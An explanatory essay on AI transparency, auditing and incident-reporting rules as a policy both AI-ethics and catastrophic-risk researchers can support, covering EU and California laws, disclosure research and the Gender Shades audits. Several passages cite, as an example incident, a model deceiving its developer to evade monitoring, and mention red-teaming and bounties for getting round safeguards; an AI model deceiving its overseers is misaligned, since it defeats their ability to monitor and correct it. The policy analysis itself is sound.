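# Transparency, auditing and reliability requirements for AI as a policy for both present harms and catastrophic risks

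## The measures, the two research communities and the terms

Transparency, auditing and reliability requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) make companies that build or use AI systems disclose information about them, let others examine them and show that they work. Some people support these requirements because they worry about present harms, which AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, wrongful decisions, faulty products and loss of privacy. Others worry about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale because someone misuses it or people lose control of it.

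A duty to report serious incidents to a public authority appeals to both groups. A civil-rights researcher would want it because when a hiring tool rejects a woman for her ethnicity, she sees only her own rejection, while the company that runs the tool can see the pattern across applicants. A catastrophic-risk researcher would want it because a model that deceives its own developer is a warning that governments and other developers can act on only if they hear of it.

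Legislators have written versions of this duty that lean toward either present harms or catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of the legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. That last clause could cover the hiring tool. California's SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most capable models, has no such clause. Its "critical safety incidents" include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and notes that New York's RAISE Act has since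 adopted California's.

Most of these clauses apply only after someone has been harmed. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the deception clause in SB 53 is the only trigger in the two laws that clearly doesn't require confirmed harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights in Europe. This leaves a gap, because a developer may see its model help a user with a biological weapon but have no way of knowing whether anyone later used the weapon.

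*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a reporting duty into an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence for failing to report. The EU rule sets a period of two days for infrastructure incidents, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise. California sets fifteen days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions surveyed have no reporting duty of their own, though two of them, France and Germany, get one directly from EU law. The duties in the other ten have gaps. Because a legal duty may have no effect in practice, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks separately for a legal obligation, for coverage of near misses, and for official records since 2024 that show an authority receiving or handling actual incidents.

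### What the terms mean

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation in Washington, Bogen (2025) found that people sometimes treat auditing, impact assessment, evaluation and assurance as synonyms and sometimes as quite distinct. This loose usage matters when a law depends on the differences between the terms.

A transparency requirement is a duty to give stated information about an AI system or its developer to the public, a regulator or the people affected. An evaluation is a test or analysis of what a system does, or of how a company manages it. A company can evaluate its own product without telling anyone. An audit examines a system or company against stated claims or standards and reports a conclusion. A third-party auditor is neither the developer of the system nor a customer for it. Reliability is the probability that a system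 does what people require of it under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of uses.

Transparency, auditing and reliability requirements depend on each other. Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that types up doctors' dictation, and publishes a claim that it gets 98 of every 100 drug names right. An auditor collects fresh dictation from working wards, runs the program and counts the errors. The count shows whether the claim is true, but somebody still has to decide what is good enough and set a standard, say 999 in 1,000, because even a low error rate adds up to many errors over many uses. The auditor needs the published figure in order to have a definite claim to check, and without the audit the hospital has to take the company's word. The lack of a standard is easier to overlook, because the company can publish a poor figure, pass an honest audit of it and go on selling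 the program.

The value of an audit depends on its purpose. Bogen divides the purposes into informing people about a system, evaluating whether its safeguards are adequate, communicating its effects to those concerned, and changing what companies do. In red-teaming, for example, testers attack a system to make it misbehave. Bogen argues that red-teaming to discover unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who are free to test as they choose. Specialists with a fixed protocol may be better at finding out whether a particular safeguard holds. An advocate who wants evidence for a discrimination case needs a measured difference in outcomes between groups that a court or regulator can act on.

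Audits also vary in independence, which depends on who picks the systems to examine, who chooses the questions and who decides whether anyone outside reads the answers. Some researchers want auditors to give each conclusion an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence it deserves given what the auditor could see.

### The measures people have proposed

The list below covers the main proposals. In it, a frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law defines the term differently. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models.

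| Measure | What it contains | Who receives the information | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and data documentation | What the developer built, from what data and for which uses | Companies that buy or build on the model, regulators, researchers | Reject a system that does not suit the purpose; look for gaps in the data that predict errors |
| Notices to affected people | The fact that an AI system took part in a decision about them | Job applicants, patients, tenants, benefit claimants | Ask for reasons, contest the decision, complain to a regulator |
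| Published test results | Scores for accuracy, bias or dangerous abilities | Customers, researchers, the press, other developers | Compare systems; repeat the tests and dispute the scores |
| Safety frameworks | A frontier developer's plan for severe risks | Regulators, the public, the developer's own staff | Hold the developer to its plan; criticise a weak one |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, when, and with what harm | A public authority and, if it passes them on, other developers and the public | Intervene, warn others, look for repeated causes |
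| Internal audits | The company's own check of its systems and procedures | Managers and the board | Repair or stop a product; keep a record for later overseers |
| Third-party audits | An outsider's conclusion about stated claims or standards | Whoever commissioned the audit, and the public if the auditor may publish | Correct false claims, demand changes, refuse to buy |
| Performance standards | The level a system must reach, and how to measure it | Developers, auditors, buyers, courts | Decide whether a system passes; keep a failing one off the market |
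| Monitoring after release | Logs, alarms and complaints from actual use | The developer or the organisation using the system; a regulator where the law requires it | Notice failures, trace their causes, withdraw the system |

Notices to affected people almost exclusively address present harms, and safety frameworks address catastrophic risk. The other measures could address either, depending on what the rule requires companies to record. For example, a list of the languages in the training data helps someone studying unequal error rates but is of little use to someone assessing whether the model can help make a pathogen.

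The measures also support one another, most clearly in the way notices to affected people help monitoring. Providers run automated classifiers over a system's inputs and outputs, send flagged exchanges to slower and more thorough checks, and review logs in bulk later. These checks miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harms are spread so thinly over many people that neither the developer nor the organisation using the system can detect them without reports from those affected. A tenant who doesn't know that software scored her application can't send such a report. Notifying her therefore also helps monitoring, because it makes possible reports of harms that the logs don't show. Monitoring can add to present harms too,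 since the logs that help investigators reconstruct an incident hold users' personal data.

### How disclosure should work, and where it fails

A document does not by itself make anyone safer. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen American and three international, in fields from corporate accounts to drinking water. They gave the name "targeted transparency" to rules that require companies or other organisations to publish specific facts for a specific purpose. Freedom-of-information laws, by contrast, open up government in general.

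When a transparency rule works, it does so through a series of steps that Fung and colleagues call the action cycle. For example, restaurants in Los Angeles have to post a hygiene grade at the entrance. A diner sees a C, understands it and eats elsewhere. The owner notices the empty tables, connects them with the grade and cleans the kitchen. The rule fails if any step fails, and it can miss its aim even if every step succeeds. Suppose a label meant to reduce heart disease persuades shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar, but the biscuits they choose contain more saturated fat. In Fung and colleagues' terms, the label has had an effect because it changed what shoppers bought, but it was not effective because it did not serve its aim.

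People use information in their choices only if it is worth having, it reaches them when and where they decide, and they understand it. The restaurant card meets all three conditions. The safety data sheets that American employers must provide for hazardous chemicals fail badly on the third. In one study, workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained. Better writing would not have solved the whole problem, because many workers found it daunting to change jobs or to persuade a manager to use a different chemical, which limited what they could do with the information.

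Disclosure rules can also fail because of how companies respond. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, a short review of later research, describe hospitals that had to disclose some aspects of patient safety and not others. Such a rule can lead a hospital to let the unreported risks grow, or to discourage the sickest patients because they would worsen its figures. The review also describes some chemical companies that cut their toxic emissions once they had to disclose them, before the public or the press had reacted, so disclosure can sometimes change a company's behavior before it loses any customers.

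AI disclosure is often weak because the people it is meant to protect cannot act on it. A job applicant cannot pick another screening tool, because the employer chose it. With catastrophic risk, the people in danger may never have dealt with the developer at all. In both cases someone with more power has to act on the information for them, such as a regulator, a large buyer, a court, a journalist or a campaigning group. Weil and colleagues allow for such intermediaries, who translate complicated information or apply political pressure, but warn that their aims may differ from those of the people they speak for.

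According to the same review, governments should look for a tool other than disclosure when experts have no agreed way to measure the problem, when nobody can explain the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to run the system. A ban makes more sense than a label when a hazard is unacceptable however well people understand it, as with mercury in food. Parts of AI policy meet several of these conditions at once.

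### The two communities and the labels "near-term" and "long-term"

Researchers of present harms usually call their field AI ethics, and researchers of catastrophic risk call theirs AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. They had a language model score nearly all of them on how far each engages with the other field. Based on the scores, 95.4% of the papers fell into the category "disengagement", 59 papers into "critical bridging" and 32 into "radical confrontation". The high rate of disengagement reflects silence more than hostility, because a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score, and a paper on a fairness metric, for example, may have no reason to mention it.

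*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80% of collaborations were within either AI safety or AI ethics. Even so, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both literatures are concerned with transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces the long-term side of the division to the field's early days. In 1965, I. J. Good wrote of machines that would improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to find talk of more ambitious ones embarrassing. Deep learning and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) revived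 the old concern, and a backlash followed. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that the hand-wringing over an existential threat was "a distraction from the very real problems" of sexism, racism and inequality in existing systems. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and urged them to work on things both wanted, including policy. He also saw an irony in how some futurists apply the principle that all people count equally. The principle is a reason to oppose racial bias, but extending it to everyone who might live in the future leads them to rank today's racial bias below the survival of later generations.

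By then "near-term" and "long-term" had become the usual names for the split. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described two "seemingly separate communities" and called the separation a mistake, because policies and collaborations set up now could shape long-term outcomes, and people working on immediate problems could use the long-term researchers' forecasting. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, feared that the perceived split would become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure without settling their different reasons for it. The dispute continued, and Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, found the ethics and regulatory communities still struggling to "think two thoughts at the same time".

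In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) criticized the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They showed that a single author could define "near-term" by when a problem arises and "long-term" by how advanced the technology is. In one dispute affected by this confusion, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, although Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon. Their real disagreement was over whether work on the problem now was important and likely to achieve anything.

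In place of the labels Prunkl and Whittlestone put four dimensions, each a matter of degree. Applied to the two incidents from the beginning, they come out roughly like this:

| Dimension | What researchers choose between | A hiring tool that discriminates | A model that deceives its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current systems, or much more advanced ones | Current | Current, with greater fears about later systems |
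| Impacts | Immediate effects, or effects much further off | Immediate, perhaps also lasting | An immediate warning of a possible later harm |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems, or speculative ones | Well understood | Investigators may confirm the deception; where it would lead is uncertain |
| Extremity | Effects at every scale, or mainly very large ones | Grave for each person, possibly for many people | Possibly very large |

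Capabilities and impacts describe time horizons, but Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that certainty and extremity describe people's motives for choosing one problem over another. They suspect that the tension between those motives drives much of the division.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" fit worse in 2026 than they did when Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote. Loss of control and deceptive models were standard examples of long-term risks, but a Californian developer now has fifteen days to report them if they meet the terms of SB 53. Baum had allowed for this change when he remarked that what was then long-term AI "may one day become near-term AI". The labels also mislead about present harms because, as Prunkl and Whittlestone observed, injustices that today's systems perpetuate could have long-lasting and even irreversible consequences for inequality.

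The two communities still differ mostly in the certainty and extremity of the harms they address. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe AI ethics as concerned with injustice and tangible harm, and AI safety as anticipatory, focused on what a system's capabilities might lead to. Someone who studies tangible harm can accept a reporting duty that applies only after harm occurs and requires a full account of who suffered it, but for someone who fears a catastrophe, that report would come too late.

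## The case for a shared policy

People who disagree about which harms matter most can still want the same law. Stix and Maas based their 2021 proposal on that observation. They suspect that the gap between researchers focused on present harms and those focused on catastrophic risks is smaller than it looks. But even if the gap is as wide as people claim, they think both sides can cooperate on particular policies while keeping their own goals.

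### What a divided field costs

When experts give a legislator two incompatible recommendations about AI, the legislator can pick the cheaper one or do nothing. Stix and Maas worry that a fragmented expert community will delay policies that both sides regard as urgent. According to an article for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, companies and others with an interest in the outcome find it easier to dismiss ethical objections when the people raising them are fighting each other.

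Stix and Maas compare the dispute over AI with three older controversies, over nanotechnology, recombinant DNA and missile defence. The nanotechnology dispute looks most like the one over AI. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build things atom by atom, and warned that machines able to copy themselves might run out of control. As public funding for nanotechnology grew, many materials chemists came to see his ideas as a threat to the field's reputation. In a published exchange in 2003, Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told Drexler that such machines were impossible and that Drexler had scared children. An American law passed that year funded a large research programme and required only a one-time study of whether molecular-scale manufacturing was feasible.

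Biologists handled recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, more cooperatively. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the risks. The next year scientists met at Asilomar in California and, although they disagreed about how dangerous the work was, agreed on laboratory precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The American government's 1976 guidelines built on these precautions. But the organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, which made agreement much easier.

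American scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1960s did so for different reasons. Some thought the systems wouldn't work. Others feared that even a partly effective system would push the Soviet Union to build more missiles. The scientists argued their case to their own government and to Soviet colleagues, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such systems.

The three cases show that experts can agree on a precaution before they agree on how large the danger is. They can't show that agreement among experts gets policies adopted. Both superpowers had their own reasons to sign in 1972, and the biologists at Asilomar were mostly making rules for themselves, whereas AI researchers want rules that bind some of the richest companies in the world.

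### Agreement without a shared theory

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this sort of settlement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), an article about how judges work. Two judges may agree that a city can't ban a particular march, although one thinks free speech serves democracy and the other thinks it protects individual autonomy. They decide the case on narrow grounds without resolving that disagreement. Legislation can work the same way. People support a law to protect endangered species because they think humans owe something to other species, want stable ecosystems, or think an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

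Sunstein contrasted this with agreement on a principle whose application people dispute. Nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but people still disagree about whether abortion is wrong. Most published AI principles get this second kind of agreement. Companies, governments and campaigners all endorse fairness and transparency but disagree about what a company must disclose. Stix and Maas want agreement on a concrete policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. A researcher who worries about faulty products and one who worries about loss of control could both support the scheme, provided the tests cover something each of them cares about.

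The four areas they suggest for cooperation are research norms, military AI, public discourse about AI, and political autonomy. On military AI, one researcher may fear that a weapon will mistake civilians for soldiers, and another that automated forces will escalate a crisis faster than anyone can stop it, but both can support limits on such weapons. Audits are not a separate item on the list, though the certification scheme is similar to one.

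The benefits of proceeding this way are mostly the ones Sunstein saw in the courts:

- It saves time. Judges with a full docket can't resolve moral philosophy before lunch, and AI policy can't wait for researchers to agree on how much weight future generations deserve.
- Nobody has to recant. Someone who supports an incident-reporting duty because of discrimination has not thereby accepted any forecast about superhuman machines, and a person who loses the argument over one rule has lost only that rule.
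- The agreement can change. Because the parties haven't tied the measure to a theory, they can revise it when the evidence shifts without first reopening the theory.
- People who leave each other's deepest commitments alone tend to find it easier to work together again.

*Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) gives another reason to cooperate in public. People who openly agree with the other side become what political scientists call "surprising validators". They make it harder to treat the field as two camps, and they encourage colleagues who privately agree but thought they were alone. For example, a civil-rights lawyer who testifies for a bill on catastrophic risk may persuade legislators whom the bill's usual supporters can't.

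### From the legal idea to audits and disclosure

Stix and Maas largely left it to others to apply their idea to audits and transparency, and most of those who have argued for shared measures have not used the legal vocabulary. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a report by nearly sixty people from companies, universities and civil-society groups, had already provided an early list of such measures when Stix and Maas wrote. It argued that any developer can publish ethical principles, but outsiders have no way to tell whether the developer follows them. It called for developers to make claims precise enough for other people to check, and proposed ten mechanisms to make checking possible.

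The institutional mechanisms were third-party audits, red-teaming, "bias and safety bounties" for people who find such problems, and the sharing of information about incidents. The technical ones included logs of what a system did, research on interpreting a model's internal workings, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. Brundage and colleagues also asked governments to pay for computing power for academics, so that universities could test companies' claims. Nearly all of these measures could serve either community.

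The proposals have been adopted unevenly, with incident sharing the furthest along. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, opened a public incident database in 2020, and laws in Europe and California have since created duties to report incidents. The AI Act will also require providers to build automatic logging into high-risk systems once its rules for those systems apply. The largest developers now routinely red-team their systems before release. In 2021 Twitter paid prizes to people who found bias in its image-cropping algorithm, but few companies followed, and developers now more often pay people who find ways around a model's safeguards. The United States began a pilot scheme in 2024 to give researchers computing power.

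The 2020 report was cautious about third-party audits. It recommended a task force to study how to conduct and pay for them, and people still dispute both. That caution probably helped such a mixed group agree. Most of the recommendations were for trials, tools and research, and none would have required a developer to withdraw a product that failed a test.

Later work connects the two kinds of audit more directly. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) discusses recent work on safety audits alongside older work on auditing AI's effects on society, and looks for auditing practices worth copying from other fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller suggest that tools safety researchers built to inspect a model's internal workings could support the deeper audits ethics researchers ask for. In return, methods for involving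 affected people in design could help safety researchers decide whose values a system should follow.

### How far the two fields already meet

Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to measure how little the fields work together. They began with 102,329 conference papers, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. Of the remaining papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then built a network linking co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Over 80% of collaborations in this network stay within one field. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the field labels at random.

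They also argue that a few brokers connect the fields, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the same 1% still lay on 52.9% of the routes, which weakens the claim. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, which centres on a few prolific people, and only a little from the division between safety and ethics.

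Another of their counts makes the division look less clear, since 51.0% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had both safety and ethics keywords in their publication records. A keyword match is weak evidence of interest in a subject, but the figure is hard to reconcile with two completely separate camps. Co-authorship is also a narrower measure than political agreement, because two people can support the same bill without having written a paper together.

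Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks and remedies in each field's papers into categories, then looked for papers from one field that fit the other's categories. The overlaps they found include most of what an audit or disclosure law would cover, but researchers in the two fields ask different questions about these topics.

| Shared topic | What AI ethics papers tend to ask | What AI safety papers tend to ask |
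|---|---|---|
| Explanations of what a system does | Did the people affected get an explanation, and can they act on it? | Can the developer understand, monitor and control the model? |
| Information about training data | Who is accountable for it, and does it contain copyrighted or abusive material? | What abilities does it give the model, and what does the model memorise? |
| Benchmarks and reproducibility | Are the outcomes fair? | Does the system fail, can people misuse it, and does it have abilities nobody can control? |
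| Governance | Who is liable? | Is the system robust and reliable throughout its life? |

People can support a disclosure rule whether they are concerned about present harms or catastrophic risks, which is the kind of agreement Stix and Maas would hope for. But the facts about training data that are relevant to one concern may not be relevant to the other. Legislators could require companies to disclose both sets of facts, though the form would be longer and companies would resist it more.

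The best evidence of a common demand comes from the 163 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not class as ignoring the other field. These include papers that bridge the two fields or confront the other one, and 72 that only set the two fields' concerns side by side. About three-quarters of the 163, in almost equal proportions from each field, question whether safety tests support the conclusions people draw from them. Ethics papers criticize many benchmarks for lacking a definition of what they measure. Safety papers report that a probe meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true may only be detecting the word "not". Requiring developers to justify their tests would answer both criticisms.

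The two fields overlap less on oversight and reliability. Of the safety papers that seriously try to connect the fields, 13 out of 38 discuss public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, but only 1 out of 21 such ethics papers does. Ethics papers that attack the safety field discuss oversight more often, in 7 of 26 cases. None of the papers that connect the fields or confront the other side deals with technical robustness, which is a topic in about a fifth of the papers that ignore the other field. Reliability could be common ground, but few researchers from the two fields have worked on it together yet.

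These numbers deserve some caution because a language model assigned the themes, and nobody compared its choices with an independent human reading. The researchers did check the model's scores for the degree of engagement with the other field. Agreement was 0.48 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 only after the researchers had read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing. The broad picture is probably still reliable, but the smaller counts might not be.

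### The objection that catastrophe is a distraction

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers reject the safety field's outlook more than four times as often as safety papers reject the ethics field's, though both figures are below 2%. One complaint, which Crawford made in 2016, is that fear of catastrophe is a distraction. *Nature*'s editors made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

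The complaint rests on the argument that talent, money and political attention are limited, so whatever goes to speculative dangers is lost to people whom existing systems already hurt, and justice for them is delayed until the future risks are dealt with. Bristow and colleagues add that companies can profit from stories about powerful, uncontrollable AI whether or not the stories are true. They trace much of the public dispute to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most advanced models for at least six months. Researchers of present harms replied that the letter gave speculative risks too much weight and ignored the harm the industry was already doing.

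If the objection is right, a shared policy would serve researchers of present harms poorly, because they would be supporting a law whose publicity, budget and enforcement went to catastrophic risks. Bristow and colleagues recommend testing such contested claims where possible, and two political scientists in Zurich have tested part of this one.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most American and 1,500 British. They assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was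 of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

Headlines about extinction made readers more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Across all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

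This is decent evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make the public stop caring about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi used three large samples and registered their hypotheses in advance, and the one worrying result did not recur. But the evidence covers a single session, and people have been reading such headlines for years.

A bigger limitation is that participants can rate extinction and discrimination as equally serious, but a foundation can't spend the same grant on both, and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of sitting days. The attention that critics resent was largely official. *Big bang, low bar* recalls that existential risk had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain's summit on AI safety in November 2023. Finding out whether that attention displaced work on discrimination would require examining grants,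 lobbying records and legislative calendars. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding and lobbying out of their study and concede that these may be the main drivers of the hostility. The distraction argument has therefore failed its test on public opinion, but it remains an open question for funding and lawmaking.

### Three weaknesses

Stix and Maas concede that such an agreement may be brittle. People who support a measure for different reasons have no shared reason to keep supporting it when circumstances change, and each side may leave once it has achieved its own aim. The missile treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 after deciding it wanted the defences. In AI, the measures themselves could divide their supporters. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made a model's predictions more biased against marginalised groups.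 Supporters of a general duty to make models safer would have to decide which of those results counts as a failure.

An agreement may also cut short a worthwhile argument. If both communities avoid their differences to pass a bill, nobody has to defend weak assumptions. Some of the harshest ethics papers argue that people who fear loss of control assume AI systems work, when many deployed systems don't. That challenge is useful to safety researchers and regulators, but they might never hear it in a polite coalition. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation, also warn against turning real differences of value into a false consensus.

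The remaining danger is that the parties settle on values too vague to act on. Everyone can sign a statement in favour of transparency, but it commits them to very little. A certification scheme with named tests avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the tests, and with a limited budget the two communities will want different ones first.

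## What researchers of present harms want from audits and disclosure

Researchers of present harms want audits to focus on systems that people already use. They want an audit to show that a particular product harms an identifiable group, in a form that a journalist can publish, a regulator can act on or a claimant can take to court. According to Bogen, commercial developers are likely to treat audits as a voluntary way to manage business risk, while public-interest advocates want them to support enforcement, so that regulators can prevent a harm or make the company put it right.

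This idea of an audit comes from social science more than from accounting. For decades American researchers have run "audit studies" of discrimination in housing and employment. In a typical study, a black tester and a white tester with matching incomes ask about the same flat, and the researchers compare the answers. They don't need the landlord's permission or records. Balakrishnan (2022), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, summarises a paper by Briana Vecchione, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy that draws lessons from this history for audits of algorithms.

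### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face in a photograph is male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that errors went unnoticed with the usual test sets because these contained so few of the people on whom the programs failed. In IJB-A, a US government test set, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were women with darker skin.

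Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set of faces from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and most people in the African and Nordic countries have skin tones at opposite ends of the range. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. They then merged the types into "lighter" and "darker", partly because it is easy to be one type off when judging skin from a photograph. They judged gender from names, titles and appearance. They used only two gender categories because the companies did, though they called this view reductionist.

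In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the percentage of faces each program got wrong.

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

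Darker women made up 21.3% of the test set but about 70% of Microsoft's errors, roughly 56 of 80 misclassified faces. A buyer who saw only the first column would have missed this and might have thought the program was good enough for anyone. The make-up of the test set matters just as much. If the same software had the same error rate for each group on a set with IJB-A's proportions, its overall error would be about 2.2%, just over a third of what it was on this test set.

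Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photograph quality might explain the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked at South Africa separately, because its portraits were of comparable quality and its members had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and no one else, so photograph quality couldn't explain the whole gap. They did not blame skin tone alone, since darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

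They couldn't find out which from outside, because none of the companies described its training data or reported its program's accuracy on existing test sets. The same researchers usually want disclosure as well as audits because an outsider can measure a gap in error rates but generally needs the company's information to explain it.

The study measured errors, not the harm they caused. Getting someone's gender wrong in a photograph may do little harm, depending on how the result is used. Buolamwini and Gebru were more worried about the police, whose face recognition networks covered at least 117 million Americans. They cited an investigation of 100 police departments that found officers were more likely to stop African Americans and run face recognition searches on them. Even if error rates were equal, a group that police search more often would still suffer more of the mistakes.

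### The retest

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) describe retesting the same three companies' systems in August 2018 with the same portraits. They report that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points.

The follow-up audit also tested two companies that Gender Shades had not named. Amazon's program got 8.66% of all faces wrong and 31.37% of darker-skinned women. Kairos, a smaller company, had error rates of 6.60% and 22.50%. These 2018 error rates were similar to those of the named companies in 2017.

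Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they can't serve as a control group for the three companies that were audited. The two may have improved just as fast from a worse start, or not improved at all. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, companies can reduce this kind of bias, but the retest doesn't prove that the audit made them do it. The commentary also mentions a blog post in which Microsoft described changing its training data and testing practices after the audit came out, so the audit probably mattered, at least at Microsoft.

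The size of the improvement is also a little uncertain. Buolamwini and Gebru had put their test set online for anyone to download, so a company could test a new version on the same faces the old one had failed on. Some of the gain might not have carried over to other faces.

The companies have since replaced the versions that both studies tested, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed gender, so the 2017 error rates can't be assumed to describe current products. Buolamwini and Gebru had left open whether other kinds of face software had similar gaps. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others, although some of the most accurate algorithms had very small gaps. A false match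 is more serious than a wrong guess about gender because it can lead the police to arrest the wrong person.

### How they would design an audit

By 2022 many people were auditing algorithms, but there was little agreement on how to do it. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) surveyed 152 people in the field and interviewed ten. The paper recommends laws requiring that algorithms be independently audited against clear standards, that people be told when an algorithm is making a decision about them, and that auditors disclose the main parts of their findings so that others can review them. It also recommends that audits take account of harm that has already happened and involve the people most at risk, and that perhaps only accredited auditors should do them.

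Most of these recommendations follow from a belief that harm depends on where and how people use a system. Bogen describes a study in which the developers of a hospital AI system worked with social scientists after the system was in use. They found that nurses were important in interpreting the system's recommendations and passing them on. A test of the software alone would have missed the nurses' role, which explained much of why patients were or weren't safe.

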